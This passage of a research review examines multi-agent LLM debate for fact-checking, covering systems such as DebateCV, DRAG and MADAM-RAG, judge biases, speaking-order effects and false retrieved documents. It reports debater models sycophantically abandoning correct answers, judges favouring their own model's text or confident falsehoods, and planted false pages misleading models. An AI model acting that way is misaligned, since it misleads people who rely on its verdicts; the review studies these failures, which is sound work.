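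He and colleagues attribute this to conformity, meaning the judge avoids contradicting either debater. The format may also contribute. Because each side must argue its case, every transcript contains arguments for both "supported" and "refuted", so the evidence looks conflicting even when one argument is poor. A debate over the Nigeria claim would always include both 36% and 52%, even if the older figure was irrelevant.

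### Training on synthetic debates

To train a judge, He and colleagues needed recorded debates with known verdicts. No public collection existed, so they generated one by running the untrained system on AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims with gold evidence. The judge got 936 of these claims wrong in the 2026 version of the paper and 920 in the July version.

For each mistake the judge made, another model, the corrector, received the debate and the correct verdict and wrote a new justification for that verdict based on the debate. The judge then trained on the debates to produce the correct verdicts and their justifications. The 2026 version calls this method Debate-SFT, after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

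In the July version, the judge first trained on the debates it had already judged correctly. It then trained on pairs of answers to the debates it had misjudged, which made the corrected answer more probable and the original mistake less probable.

The corrector is given the verdict in advance and must justify it from the debate, even if both debaters missed the decisive evidence. Some of its justifications may therefore be rationalisations, and a judge trained on them could learn to give the usual answer and then generate reasons for it.

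### Is the trained debate better than a trained single model?

On 500 AVeriTeC claims with retrieved evidence, training raised DebateCV's accuracy from 53.8% to 72.8% in the 2026 version and from 53.4% to 72.0% in the July version. These gains of about 19 points measure the effect of training, since the system debates both before and after training. The effect of debate is the trained system's lead over a trained single model, which scored 70.2%. That lead is 2.6 points, or 13 claims, in the 2026 version and nine claims in the July version.

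The July version gives results for three evidence conditions. All the single models and judges in this table are Llama-3.1-8B, and the last row gives the score for always returning the same verdict.

| System | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 61.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Single model, trained | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Debate, judge untrained | 68.6 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
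| Debate, judge trained only on its correct verdicts | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Debate, judge fully trained | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| Always "refuted" | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

With retrieved evidence, training improved the single model by 24.6 points, more than it improved the debate. The fully trained debate still had a small lead over the trained single model. He et al. repeated their runs at least five times and found this lead statistically significant, so it is probably real.

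The trained judge's lead over the trained single model also depends on the corrected examples. A judge trained only on debates it had already judged correctly scored 67.2%, three points below the single model, though it had fewer claims to learn from.

The comparison is still not quite equal, because the trained judge reads arguments written by GPT-4o-mini, while the trained single model has only its own 8 billion parameters. The arguments may add knowledge that Llama lacks. In the 2026 version, accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 72.8% when the debaters' model changed, which suggests that the choice of debater matters little. Also giving the trained single model a one-sided summary by GPT-4o-mini would show whether the system needs opposing debaters or just a second model's reading of the evidence.

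He and colleagues also found that the untrained judge gave most of its correct verdicts in the first round and had a higher error rate in longer debates. The trained judge did better in every round. Harder claims probably lead to longer debates, so the extra rounds may not have caused the rise in errors.

### Why did the trained judge score 65% without evidence?

The trained debate scored 65.0% with no evidence, the most surprising result in the table. A judge that strictly followed its instructions would have answered "not enough evidence" every time and scored 7.0%.

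As with Tool-MAD, the mix of verdicts in the dataset explains much of the result. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, counts 305 refuted claims, 122 supported, 38 conflicting and 35 with not enough evidence in the 500-claim development set that He and colleagues used. The trained judge was right 325 times, only 20 more than a program that always answers "refuted". The training claims come from the same fact-checking organisations, so the judge could easily have learned that "refuted" is the best guess. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses the score from always answering "refuted", 66% on its own AVeriTeC sample, as the baseline for all its accuracies on that dataset. Other studies would be easier to interpret if they did the same.

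The stage at which accuracy improved suggests the same thing. Training on correct verdicts raised the judge's accuracy without evidence only from 46.0% to 46.8%. Training on the corrected mistakes then raised it by another 18.2 points. If many of those mistakes were unjustified neutral verdicts, as in the later test, this step mainly taught the judge to replace them with definite ones, most often "refuted".

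Guessing from the base rate is probably only part of the explanation. The claims date from 2021 or earlier, so GPT-4o-mini's training data may include the published fact-checks, and the debaters could have reproduced some answers from it. Some false claims also sound false, as the fake-news results suggested.

He and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy without evidence shows how much the system gains from analysing the evidence. The drop was 15.8 points for the untrained debate with GPT-4o as judge and 7.0 points, or 35 claims, for the trained debate. With retrieved evidence, the trained judge got 55 more claims right than a program that always answers "refuted", and 20 of those 55 did not require the evidence.

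#### What happened to the neutral verdicts?

After training, the judge's rate of wrong "conflicting evidence" verdicts fell from 26.2% to 1.5%, and its rate of wrong "not enough evidence" verdicts fell from 9.4% to 2.0%. These figures alone don't show that the judge became better at weighing arguments, because a program that always answered "refuted" would make neither error.

The untrained judge made 233 errors on the 500 claims. The published rates imply that about 165 of these were wrong neutral verdicts and about 70 were wrong verdicts of supported or refuted. The trained judge made 140 errors, about 16 of them wrong neutral verdicts and about 125 wrong verdicts of supported or refuted. Training therefore removed nearly all the wrong neutral verdicts but increased the number of wrong supported or refuted verdicts by more than half.

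Accuracy gives equal weight to a mistaken "refuted" and an unnecessary "conflicting evidence". For someone reading a fact-check, the mistaken "refuted" is usually worse, because it gives them a false belief instead of a reason to keep looking. Whether the training is an improvement in practice depends on how much worse that error is.

### Newer judges make the opposite mistake

DebateCV's training may also be badly suited to newer models, which tend to use neutral verdicts too rarely. Xu gave several judges AVeriTeC claims with their gold evidence and had them choose among all four verdicts without a debate. Of 150 claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting evidence", GPT-5.6 Terra called 29.3% supported or refuted, Claude Sonnet 5 30.0%, gpt-oss-120b 48.0% and Mistral Small 4 21.3%. One such claim was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refuted it for healthy people but contained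 a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models voted to refute it, with an average confidence of 0.96.

The models made this error even though the prompt listed the situations that call for "conflicting evidence", told the judge not to label such cases "refuted" and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that only named the four verdicts, the error rate rose to between 59% and 64% for all four models. Clear instructions are therefore a partial remedy, and they require far fewer resources than training.

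Part of the problem seems to come from how the judges make the final decision rather than how they read the evidence. In a new conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims to which it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The question may have drawn the models' attention to the second side, so this doesn't prove that they had noticed it the first time.

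Panels of judges help only if their rule for combining verdicts protects minority votes. In about half of the three-model panel's errors of this kind, two judges outvoted a third that had chosen a neutral verdict. When a single vote for "conflicting evidence" was enough to decide the panel's verdict, the error rate fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on clearly supported or refuted claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

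Xu's error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has separately measured how reliable the "conflicting evidence" label is. The rates still show that the direction of a judge's bias can change with the model, the prompt and perhaps the presence of a debate. He and colleagues trained a small judge that had used neutral verdicts too often. The same training could worsen a judge that already avoids neutral verdicts, so an experimenter would need to measure the bias first.

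### Conformity among the debaters

Debaters may abandon the right answer before a judge reads the debate. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with others at the expense of accuracy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common sense, rather than with fact-checking.

Du's protocol has no judge. When two copies of Llama-3.3-70B debated common-sense questions on which they disagreed at first and one was right, 86% of the debates failed to end with both right. For two copies of Qwen3-32B, the failure rate was 82%. These failures include debates that ended in continued disagreement.

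Adding a judge lowered the rate to about 41% for both pairs. This drop is less impressive than it sounds because the judge has to choose an answer rather than leave a disagreement open. When one of the two debaters is right, tossing a coin after their first answers would be wrong 50% of the time, only about nine points worse than the judge did after five rounds of argument.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Debaters that echoed more also gave up right answers more often (correlation 0.90). The two measures overlap, since a debater that switches to its opponent's answer is likely to get a high echoing rating, and this inflates the correlation.

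The researchers tried to remedy this by giving the debaters personalities on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Debates did worst when every debater was a peacemaker, and the researchers recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. The best of 45 combinations for the Qwen pair scored 83.9% on the common-sense questions, only slightly above the 83.6% for debaters without assigned personalities and below the 85.5% for a single model. Changing the judge's personality made little difference.

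Promising debaters a payoff for correct answers did not help either. The idea came from surveys in which paying people reduced partisan bias. When the prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) included such a promise, debaters changed from right to wrong answers as often as before.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticises earlier studies of sycophancy for not separating the influence of the other debaters' arguments from that of the prompt's structure. A debater may change its answer simply because the prompt repeats the question.

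Assigning a debater a side protects it from pressure to agree with its opponent only if the rest of the prompt is consistent with that side. In later rounds, DebateCV shows the affirmative debater its opponent's argument and asks, "Do you agree with this perspective?" This question could lead a sycophantic model to concede.

### Does a confident falsehood beat a cautious truth?

Assigning sides also increases the risk that a judge that can't settle the facts will go by tone, because one debater has to make a false statement sound convincing. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a test of this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. One model receives the correct answer and explains it neutrally, while another receives a false answer and defends it forcefully, with no sign of doubt. Both have the same word limit. A third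 model, the judge, reads the two arguments in random order, chooses one and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The proposed measure combines how often the judge picks the false answer with how confident it is.

In that design, the forceful answer is always the false one. A judge that tended to reject emotional language would do well even with no factual knowledge, and a judge that favored it would do badly even if it could easily identify neutrally worded falsehoods. Adding debates with a forceful true answer and a neutral false one would separate the effect of tone from that of content.

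One possible remedy is to ignore how confident an argument sounds and use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words while writing it. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a debate about essay grades, a very different task from fact-checking. One debater proposed a reading of the essay and another criticised that reading. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the word probabilities scored 0.80 at identifying serious reasoning failures in the proposer's arguments, but only 0.63 for the critic's. A judge that used these probabilities could discount some bad proposals, but it would have little basis for discounting a bad objection.

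*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, debaters are more persuasive when they argue for the answer the model would have given anyway. If this extends to factual claims, assigning sides doesn't give both verdicts an equal chance. The effect would favor the right verdict when the model's memory is correct and the wrong one when it is out of date. In the Nigeria debate, a model that remembered 36% would argue better for the wrong side.

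### Preference for the judge's own model

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model. One plausible reason is that a judge finds its own habits of wording and argument more natural. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this preference in medical conversations that involved no debate. Because a model's own answers might really be better, it compared each judge's ranking of its own conversations with other judges' rankings of the same conversations. Eight models judged conversations of four lengths, and all 32 estimates showed a preference for the judge's own work. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own conversations 0.89 places higher on average than outside judges did.

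The strength of the preference varies between models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which evaluated how models handle customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own model family. The preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges' choices with reference judgments, reports that models that reason at length before answering also show the preference.

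This bias can favour one side of a fact-checking debate only if the two sides use different models. Both of DebateCV's debaters run on GPT-4o-mini, so a preference for a particular writing style would help them equally. PROClaim was more exposed, since its defence and one of its three judges were both DeepSeek models, but the debating models switched roles, so each argued both sides. Using the same model for both debaters is a simpler solution, but it makes their errors more alike.

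A judge can also review its own decision. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise an earlier judgment that might contain one of seven biases, such as a preference for long answers. The model didn't defend its own decisions, as a model that favours its own writing might. Its accuracy after the review changed by at most 0.8 percentage points when the prompt attributed the judgment to another model. A general request for self-criticism worked nearly as well as naming the bias, which is useful because an experimenter often doesn't know which bias to expect.

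### The order of speaking

The first speaker in a debate can influence the rest of it, because the others respond to its argument and may adopt its framing. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this with three debaters who answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds and decided by majority. Two debaters were copies of a weaker model, and the third was a stronger model. They ran each debate twice, once with the stronger model first and once with it last, for ten pairs of models and 798 questions.

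The stronger model's influence is the share of debates that ended with its answer, counting only those in which the two models had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one of their answers. When the stronger model spoke last, its influence was much lower, and the group was also less accurate.

Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy. Yao and colleagues also used personality prompts, but with less effect. The designer has to know which model is stronger, because a stubborn debater with the wrong answer would do more damage.

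Judges also show order effects. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges chose the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, in a sample of 72. Reversing the order changed the verdicts of D2D's judges in only 12 of 200 debates. In those 12, the score moved by no more than five of the 35 points, so the change affected only close debates.

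The first speaker doesn't always have the advantage. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, the misinformed debater had the most influence when it spoke last. Xu and colleagues suggest a distinction that may explain some of the conflicting results. Rearranging finished answers in a prompt changes only the order in which a model reads them, and later answers may then carry more weight, whereas changing who speaks first also changes what the later speakers write.

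Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, the safest remedy is to run the debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign of doubt, though this doubles the computation. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning require less computation, and in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) they reduced the effect of an argument's position and length when models ranked arguments from existing debates.

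Training could also correct a bias caused by speaking order, as long as that order never changes. In DebateCV, the affirmative side always opens, so a judge that initially favored the first speaker would have given too many "supported" verdicts on the training claims, and the corrections would have taught it to compensate. If a user then let the negative side open, the same compensation would lead to too few "supported" verdicts.

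### Political leaning

A model can pick up political attitudes from its training text, and a debate may strengthen or shift them. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral debater discuss political questions in all six possible speaking orders. The order had a statistically significant effect on the debaters' attitudes on abortion (*p* = 0.0002), climate change (*p* = 0.00004) and gun violence (*p* = 0.01). All three debaters leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did.

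The difference had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. In their other debates, the researchers had the neutral debater speak first so that neither party set the tone. This precaution may matter more in a system that can stop early, such as DebateCV. Its judge can end a debate after one round, when the first speaker's influence on attitudes was strongest in the researchers' debates.

These debates were about opinions, which have no correct verdict, so the study measures influence rather than error. A judge's political leaning could still affect its verdict on a factual claim whose wording leaves room for interpretation. One of DebateCV's test claims was "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking". The affirmative debater argued that Biden's plan to stop new oil and gas permits on public land amounted to a ban in practice. The negative debater replied that Biden had explicitly rejected a complete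 ban, and the judge ruled the claim refuted, as the human fact-checkers had. To test for a leaning, an experimenter could pair such claims with equally ambiguous ones about politicians from the other party and compare how strictly the judge reads each.

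## What happens when the retrieved evidence is conflicting or false?

Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict if the search returns bad evidence. DebateCV's trained judge, for example, was about 11 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with gold evidence. Bad evidence comes in several kinds, and the remedy for one may not work for another. The table illustrates each kind using the Nigeria claim, with invented examples except for the 2008 figure.

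| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | An article about traffic in Lagos | Discard it or search again |
| Outdated figure | The 36% for 2008 | Compare its date with the period in the claim |
| Different meanings | Two surveys that define "urban" differently | Keep both and say which definition the claim uses |
| Real disagreement | Two current surveys with the same definition and different results | Compare their methods or give a neutral verdict |
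| False page | A website with an invented figure | Check the source and look for independent confirmation |

A filter such as MADKE's selection step can remove the article about traffic, but it will probably keep the false page because that page looks highly relevant.

Evidence can also seem to conflict because a claim has several parts. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post saying that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The evidence may support the rise in deaths but refute the link to vaccines. The sources don't contradict each other, but the system still has to decide which part matters most to the claim.

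False pages do the most damage. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* tested this on questions about common sense, ethics and general knowledge, rather than on claims. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and it made little difference whether the passage was written as a rumour, satire or propaganda. Irrelevant passages usually lowered accuracy by no more than six points, but they had nothing to do with the question, and a passage about another person with the same name would be harder to ignore.

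### DRAG: a debate about the search, then one about the answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, deal mainly with irrelevant and incomplete evidence. In one of their examples, a question about a band retrieves a page about a film of the same name. Their system, Debate-Augmented RAG (DRAG), first holds a debate about what to search for. The pool of queries contains only the original question at the start, and each round works as follows:

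1. The program retrieves three Wikipedia paragraphs for every query in the pool.
2. The proponent has to argue that these paragraphs are enough to answer the question.
3. The opponent has to argue that they are not, and must either rewrite a query or add a new one.
4. The judge names the winner. If the proponent wins, the pool stays as it is and the search ends. If the opponent wins, the program updates the pool and a new round begins, up to a limit of three.

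If *Q* is the current pool, the opponent's proposal is

*Q*ₙₑₓₜ = (*Q* ∩ *Q*ᵤₛₑfᵤₗ) ∪ *Q*ₙₑw,

which means that the useful queries stay and the new ones join them.

In the second debate, which is about the answer, only the proponent has the retrieved paragraphs, and the opponent answers from memory. Hu and colleagues chose this setup because they expected debaters with the same documents to accept them uncritically. Each debater then reads the other's answer and revises its own. After three rounds, a judge chooses between the final answers without seeing the paragraphs.

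One question was whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The proponent mentioned a passage about his marriage to Laurie Forman but answered "Nina", who was a girlfriend. The opponent recalled a different girlfriend, Jackie. After reading each other's answers, both switched to the correct answer, Laurie.

Another debate went wrong because of the judge. The question was where the father of Elizabeth of Rhuddlan was born. One debater cited the documents, which named her father as King Edward I, and correctly answered Westminster. The other ended the debate insisting that her father was a baron who did not appear in the documents, and answered Oxford Castle. The judge had no documents to check and chose Oxford Castle.

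#### DRAG's results

Hu and colleagues tested DRAG with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. None of the datasets involves claim verification. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA mostly ask for single facts, while 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA require several. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that call for common sense, so it comes closest to claim verification. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

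| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no documents | 17.4 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 63.2 |
| Du's debate, no documents | 21.8 | 56.4 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 66.2 |
| One search, one answer | 38.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
| Best competing method | 44.0 | 63.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 66.2 |
| Search debate only | 38.2 | 57.2 | 39.6 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 64.6 |
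| Answer debate only | 34.4 | 60.4 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 68.8 |
| DRAG | 36.8 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 69.2 |
| DRAG, both debaters have the documents | 35.2 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 68.2 |
| DRAG, one round of answers | 37.6 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 71.0 |

DRAG helped with questions that need several facts or some reasoning. On 2Wiki, it got 70 more questions right than a method that searches once and then answers once. On the three single-fact datasets it made almost no difference, and other methods did better.

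The search debate contributed little. The final pool held 1.06 to 1.17 queries on average, so the opponent rarely managed to add one. Adding the search debate to the answer debate raised the score by 1.3 points on average, about as much as query rewriting did in Tool-MAD.

The last row of the table suggests that the exchange of arguments did not help either. With only one round, the judge chooses between two independent answers, because neither debater has read the other's. This version beat the full debate on five of the six datasets. Hu and colleagues blame "problem drift", meaning that a long debate strays from the question.

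Debate worked better when the debaters had unequal information. When both had the documents, scores fell on every dataset, by 6.8 points on 2Wiki and 3.4 on TriviaQA. This fits the Tool-MAD result, where two debaters with different search tools did better than two with the same tool.

A debater without documents can help when the search has failed. On the 176 TriviaQA questions whose retrieved paragraphs did not contain the answer, the answer debate raised accuracy from 12.5% to 29.0%, a gain of 29 questions. Over all 500 questions it gained only 18, so it must have lost about 11 where the paragraphs did contain the answer. A fact-check could lose a correct answer in the same way when a model remembers an old figure and the search has found the new one.

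### MADAM-RAG: one debater for each document

DRAG takes its documents from Wikipedia and doesn't test what happens when they contain false information. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a system called MADAM-RAG. It gives each retrieved document to a separate debater, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator then reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The debaters read this and may revise their answers. The process repeats until no debater changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

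Separating the documents should keep a single good one from getting lost among the others. If one page gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives 1956, both can be right, because one is about the basketball player and the other about a professor. The aggregator should report both years but reject a third page that gives 1998.

To test this, Wang, Prasad and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two irrelevant documents and up to two false ones, which the researchers made by replacing the correct answer in a real document with a wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

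They also used two existing datasets. FaithEval has one correct answer per question and some documents with false details, and AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions but no false documents. Each cell below gives two scores, first for a single model that reads all the documents at once, then for MADAM-RAG.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
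| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did better in every case, and its gains were largest on FaithEval. There, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% without any documents, ten points more than when given them all at once, so retrieving false evidence was worse for that model than retrieving none.

Even the best score on RAMDocs was 34.4%, so about two thirds of the responses left out a valid answer or included a false one. With Llama, the gain over a single model was only nine questions out of 500.

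Most of the improvement on FaithEval came in the first round, before the debaters had read any joint answer. With Llama, one round scored 37.8%, which was 10.5 points above the single model, and two more rounds added 5.3 points. Reading the documents separately and then combining the answers therefore helped about twice as much as the later rounds.

MADAM-RAG also has trouble when false documents outnumber true ones. In a test with 200 questions, researchers provided one document supporting each of two valid answers and up to three supporting the same wrong answer. The single model's performance fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's performance also fell but remained higher. Its aggregation procedure doesn't account for the possibility that three agreeing documents are less reliable than one.

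#### An independent test

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt MADAM-RAG with the newer GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Before Korn added any false documents, MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% correctly, while a single model reading the same ten passages answered 92.0% correctly. MADAM-RAG did not commit to an answer on 41.4% of the questions.

Some of this gap may arise because debaters in Korn's version saw one another's raw answers instead of the aggregator's summary. The task also suited the system poorly, because these questions usually have one answer and a procedure designed to preserve several may present two when it should choose one. Fact-checking likewise requires one verdict per claim. Korn also found that a planted false document misled the single model much more often than it misled systems that could search repeatedly or compare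 more passages.

### Opening a debate only when articles disagree

If most documents agree, a debate may be unnecessary. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, apply this idea to health claims. Their system picks out two key terms in the claim, writes five search queries and collects ten articles. A model then assigns three values to each article:

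- *r* is 1 if the article covers both key terms, and 0 otherwise.
- *w*, from 0 to 6, counts how many of six parts of a scientific paper the article contains: a problem statement, an experimental setup, findings, statistical significance, limitations and results.
- *v* is +1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it.

The agreement score is the weighted average of the articles' verdicts:

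σ = (*r*₁*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*r*₁*w*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*w*ₙ).

The score ranges from −1, when all the relevant articles refute the claim, to +1, when all support it. The system returns "supported" at 0.7 or above and "refuted" at −0.7 or below. Scores in between lead to a debate.

Suppose the claim is that vitamin C prevents colds and, to keep the example short, the search returns five articles:

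| Invented article | *r* | *w* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Review of earlier trials | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Hospital advice page | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Supplement seller's blog | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Trial of vitamin D | 0 | 6 | +1 |

The system excludes the vitamin D trial because it isn't relevant. The score is (−6 − 5 − 3 + 2) / (6 + 5 + 3 + 2) = −12/16 = −0.75, so the system refutes the claim without a debate. If the blog also had a paragraph on limitations, its weight would rise to 3, the score would be −11/17, or about −0.65, and the system would open a debate.

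One debater receives the supporting articles and the other receives the refuting ones. After each round, a judge decides whether it can give a verdict, and it must give one after the fifth. The program gives both sides the same number of articles, starting with those of highest weight. In the example, one debater would receive the blog and the other only the clinical trial. The program would leave out the review and the advice page, so the judge would not know that three of the four relevant articles refuted the claim.

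The weight also measures an article's form and not its accuracy. A false page that imitates a scientific paper could receive the full 6.

#### Did the debate help?

Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on three sets of health claims, each labelled supported or refuted. In StepByStep, an earlier system, a single model repeatedly generates questions and searches for the answers. The first three rows show macro-F1 scores.

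| | SciFact (188 claims) | TREC-Health (113) | HealthFC (327) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score only | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Agreement score, then debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| StepByStep | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Claims settled without a debate | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |

Adding the debate raised the score by 8.1 points on HealthFC and 3.1 on TREC-Health, but lowered it by 2.4 on SciFact. The leads over StepByStep are only 0.8 and 1.4 points, and Chen and colleagues report the best of three runs for every method, so such small differences are weak evidence of an advantage. They did not test whether one model could do as well by reading the disputed articles without a debate, so the gain on HealthFC may come partly from closer reading.

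Agreement helped identify the easy claims. Macro-F1 was between 84.0 and 92.0 on the claims settled without a debate. But checking for agreement can't detect an error that all the articles share. If every page found for the Nigeria claim repeated the 2008 figure, the score would be −1 and no debate would begin. The adaptive rule of Ning and colleagues had the same weakness.

### Which source should a debater believe?

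A debater facing two contradictory pages could consider who published them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, studied this with single models. They collected 611 real claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and refuting pages. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency published contradictory reports on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron.

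Ge and colleagues used descriptions of publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, at different stages. When Llama-3.1 answered directly, its accuracy was 71.4% without this information and 73.2% with the descriptions added to the prompt. Removing pages from unreliable publishers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.5%, and ranking passages partly by credibility lowered it to 67.8%.

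They suggest that a credible publisher's page may not contain the most relevant evidence, and that a model sometimes needs to see a misleading page to understand what is wrong with it. For a debate, this favours labelling each page with its publisher for the debaters over filtering pages beforehand.

A majority vote over the individual passages reached 79.9% accuracy because it answered "no" almost every time and 79.5% of the claims were false. Its macro-F1 was only 46.0.

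#### Repetition can outweigh credibility

Models favour some sources without being told to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting details about a fictional person or thing, each attributed to a different source. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this preference. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the user's version, although no new source had confirmed it. When a single table named two social media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text had a stronger effect than increasing the number of sources. Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore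 their original preference.

The models in this test had to pick an answer without reasoning or debate. The result is still a concern for debate, which repeats evidence by design. If two debaters quote the same false page in each of three rounds, the judge reads its content six times. Giving the judge a list in which each source appears only once could reduce this risk.

#### Scoring evidence without a debate

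CoVer, the system by Zhang and colleagues, weighs evidence without a debate. A model decides whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim. It also rates each piece from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is, and how much information the evidence contains. The average of the four ratings is the evidence's weight. The program adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total, subject to further checks.

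For the Nigeria claim, the 2008 source might receive ratings of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, with the 0.2 for its date, which would give it a weight of 0.7. The newer source, with ratings of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, would have a weight of 0.9 and win. But if the search returned two pages with the 2008 figure, their combined weight would be 1.4 and the outdated figure would win. Adding up weights works only if the program first removes pages that copy one another.

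Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer and MADAM-RAG with the same evidence on 33,686 X posts to which users had attached conflicting notes. The labels were based on other users' ratings of the notes. CoVer had a macro-F1 of 68.0. MADAM-RAG scored 47.7, barely above the 44.9 for always answering "refuted". On this task, information about sources helped more than a debate between documents. The method by Ge and colleagues, in which a single model reads descriptions of the sources, scored 73.4.

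### When every debater has read the false page

In most fact-checking debates, the debaters share their evidence, so a false page reaches all of them. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* compares three-way debates with a vote of three separate answers, and gives a false passage to the same number of models in each.

When one of the three debaters had read the misleading passage, debate was never significantly better than a vote. On ethical questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed debater sometimes persuaded the other two, who would have outnumbered it in a vote. When two or all three had read the passage, debate did better than a vote by up to 24 points. Some debaters resisted the passage and could then influence the rest. One of the three models tested benefited much less consistently.

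Debate recovered some of the loss caused by the false passage, but debates in which every participant had read it still ended 16 to 45 points below a single model that had not. These figures are for a bad case, since the researchers used only passages that two of the three tested models, acting as judges, had classed as misleading.

A one-sentence warning to the debaters that the extra information might be unreliable also helped, raising accuracy by up to 18 points when all three had read the false passage and voted at the end. The warning caused no significant loss when the passage was true. Adding a fourth model that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, probably because the debaters had already stated their answers.

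The warning takes almost no effort to add, but it may work less well in fact-checking. The debaters could answer many of the study's questions from memory once they distrusted the passage. For a claim about a recent event, they would have no relevant knowledge in memory, and the warning might only produce more neutral verdicts.

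## Does a guided debate beat one judge or a vote at the same cost?

In the most direct test so far, a guided debate did not beat one judge or a vote at the same cost. A small model that read the same evidence five times and voted was right on 196 of 300 claims. The guided debate, which used opposing roles and an auditor, cost about as much and was right on 164. When the debate's verdicts replaced only some of a single judge's, the combination was right on 195.

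Few other experiments allow this comparison. A debate makes more model calls than a single answer, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts. It often uses more evidence too, as PROClaim did. A fair test gives every method the same evidence and roughly the same computation. Motger and colleagues found that most debate designs are based on convention rather than systematic comparison, and they want future benchmarks to account for cost.

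### The Tribunal experiment

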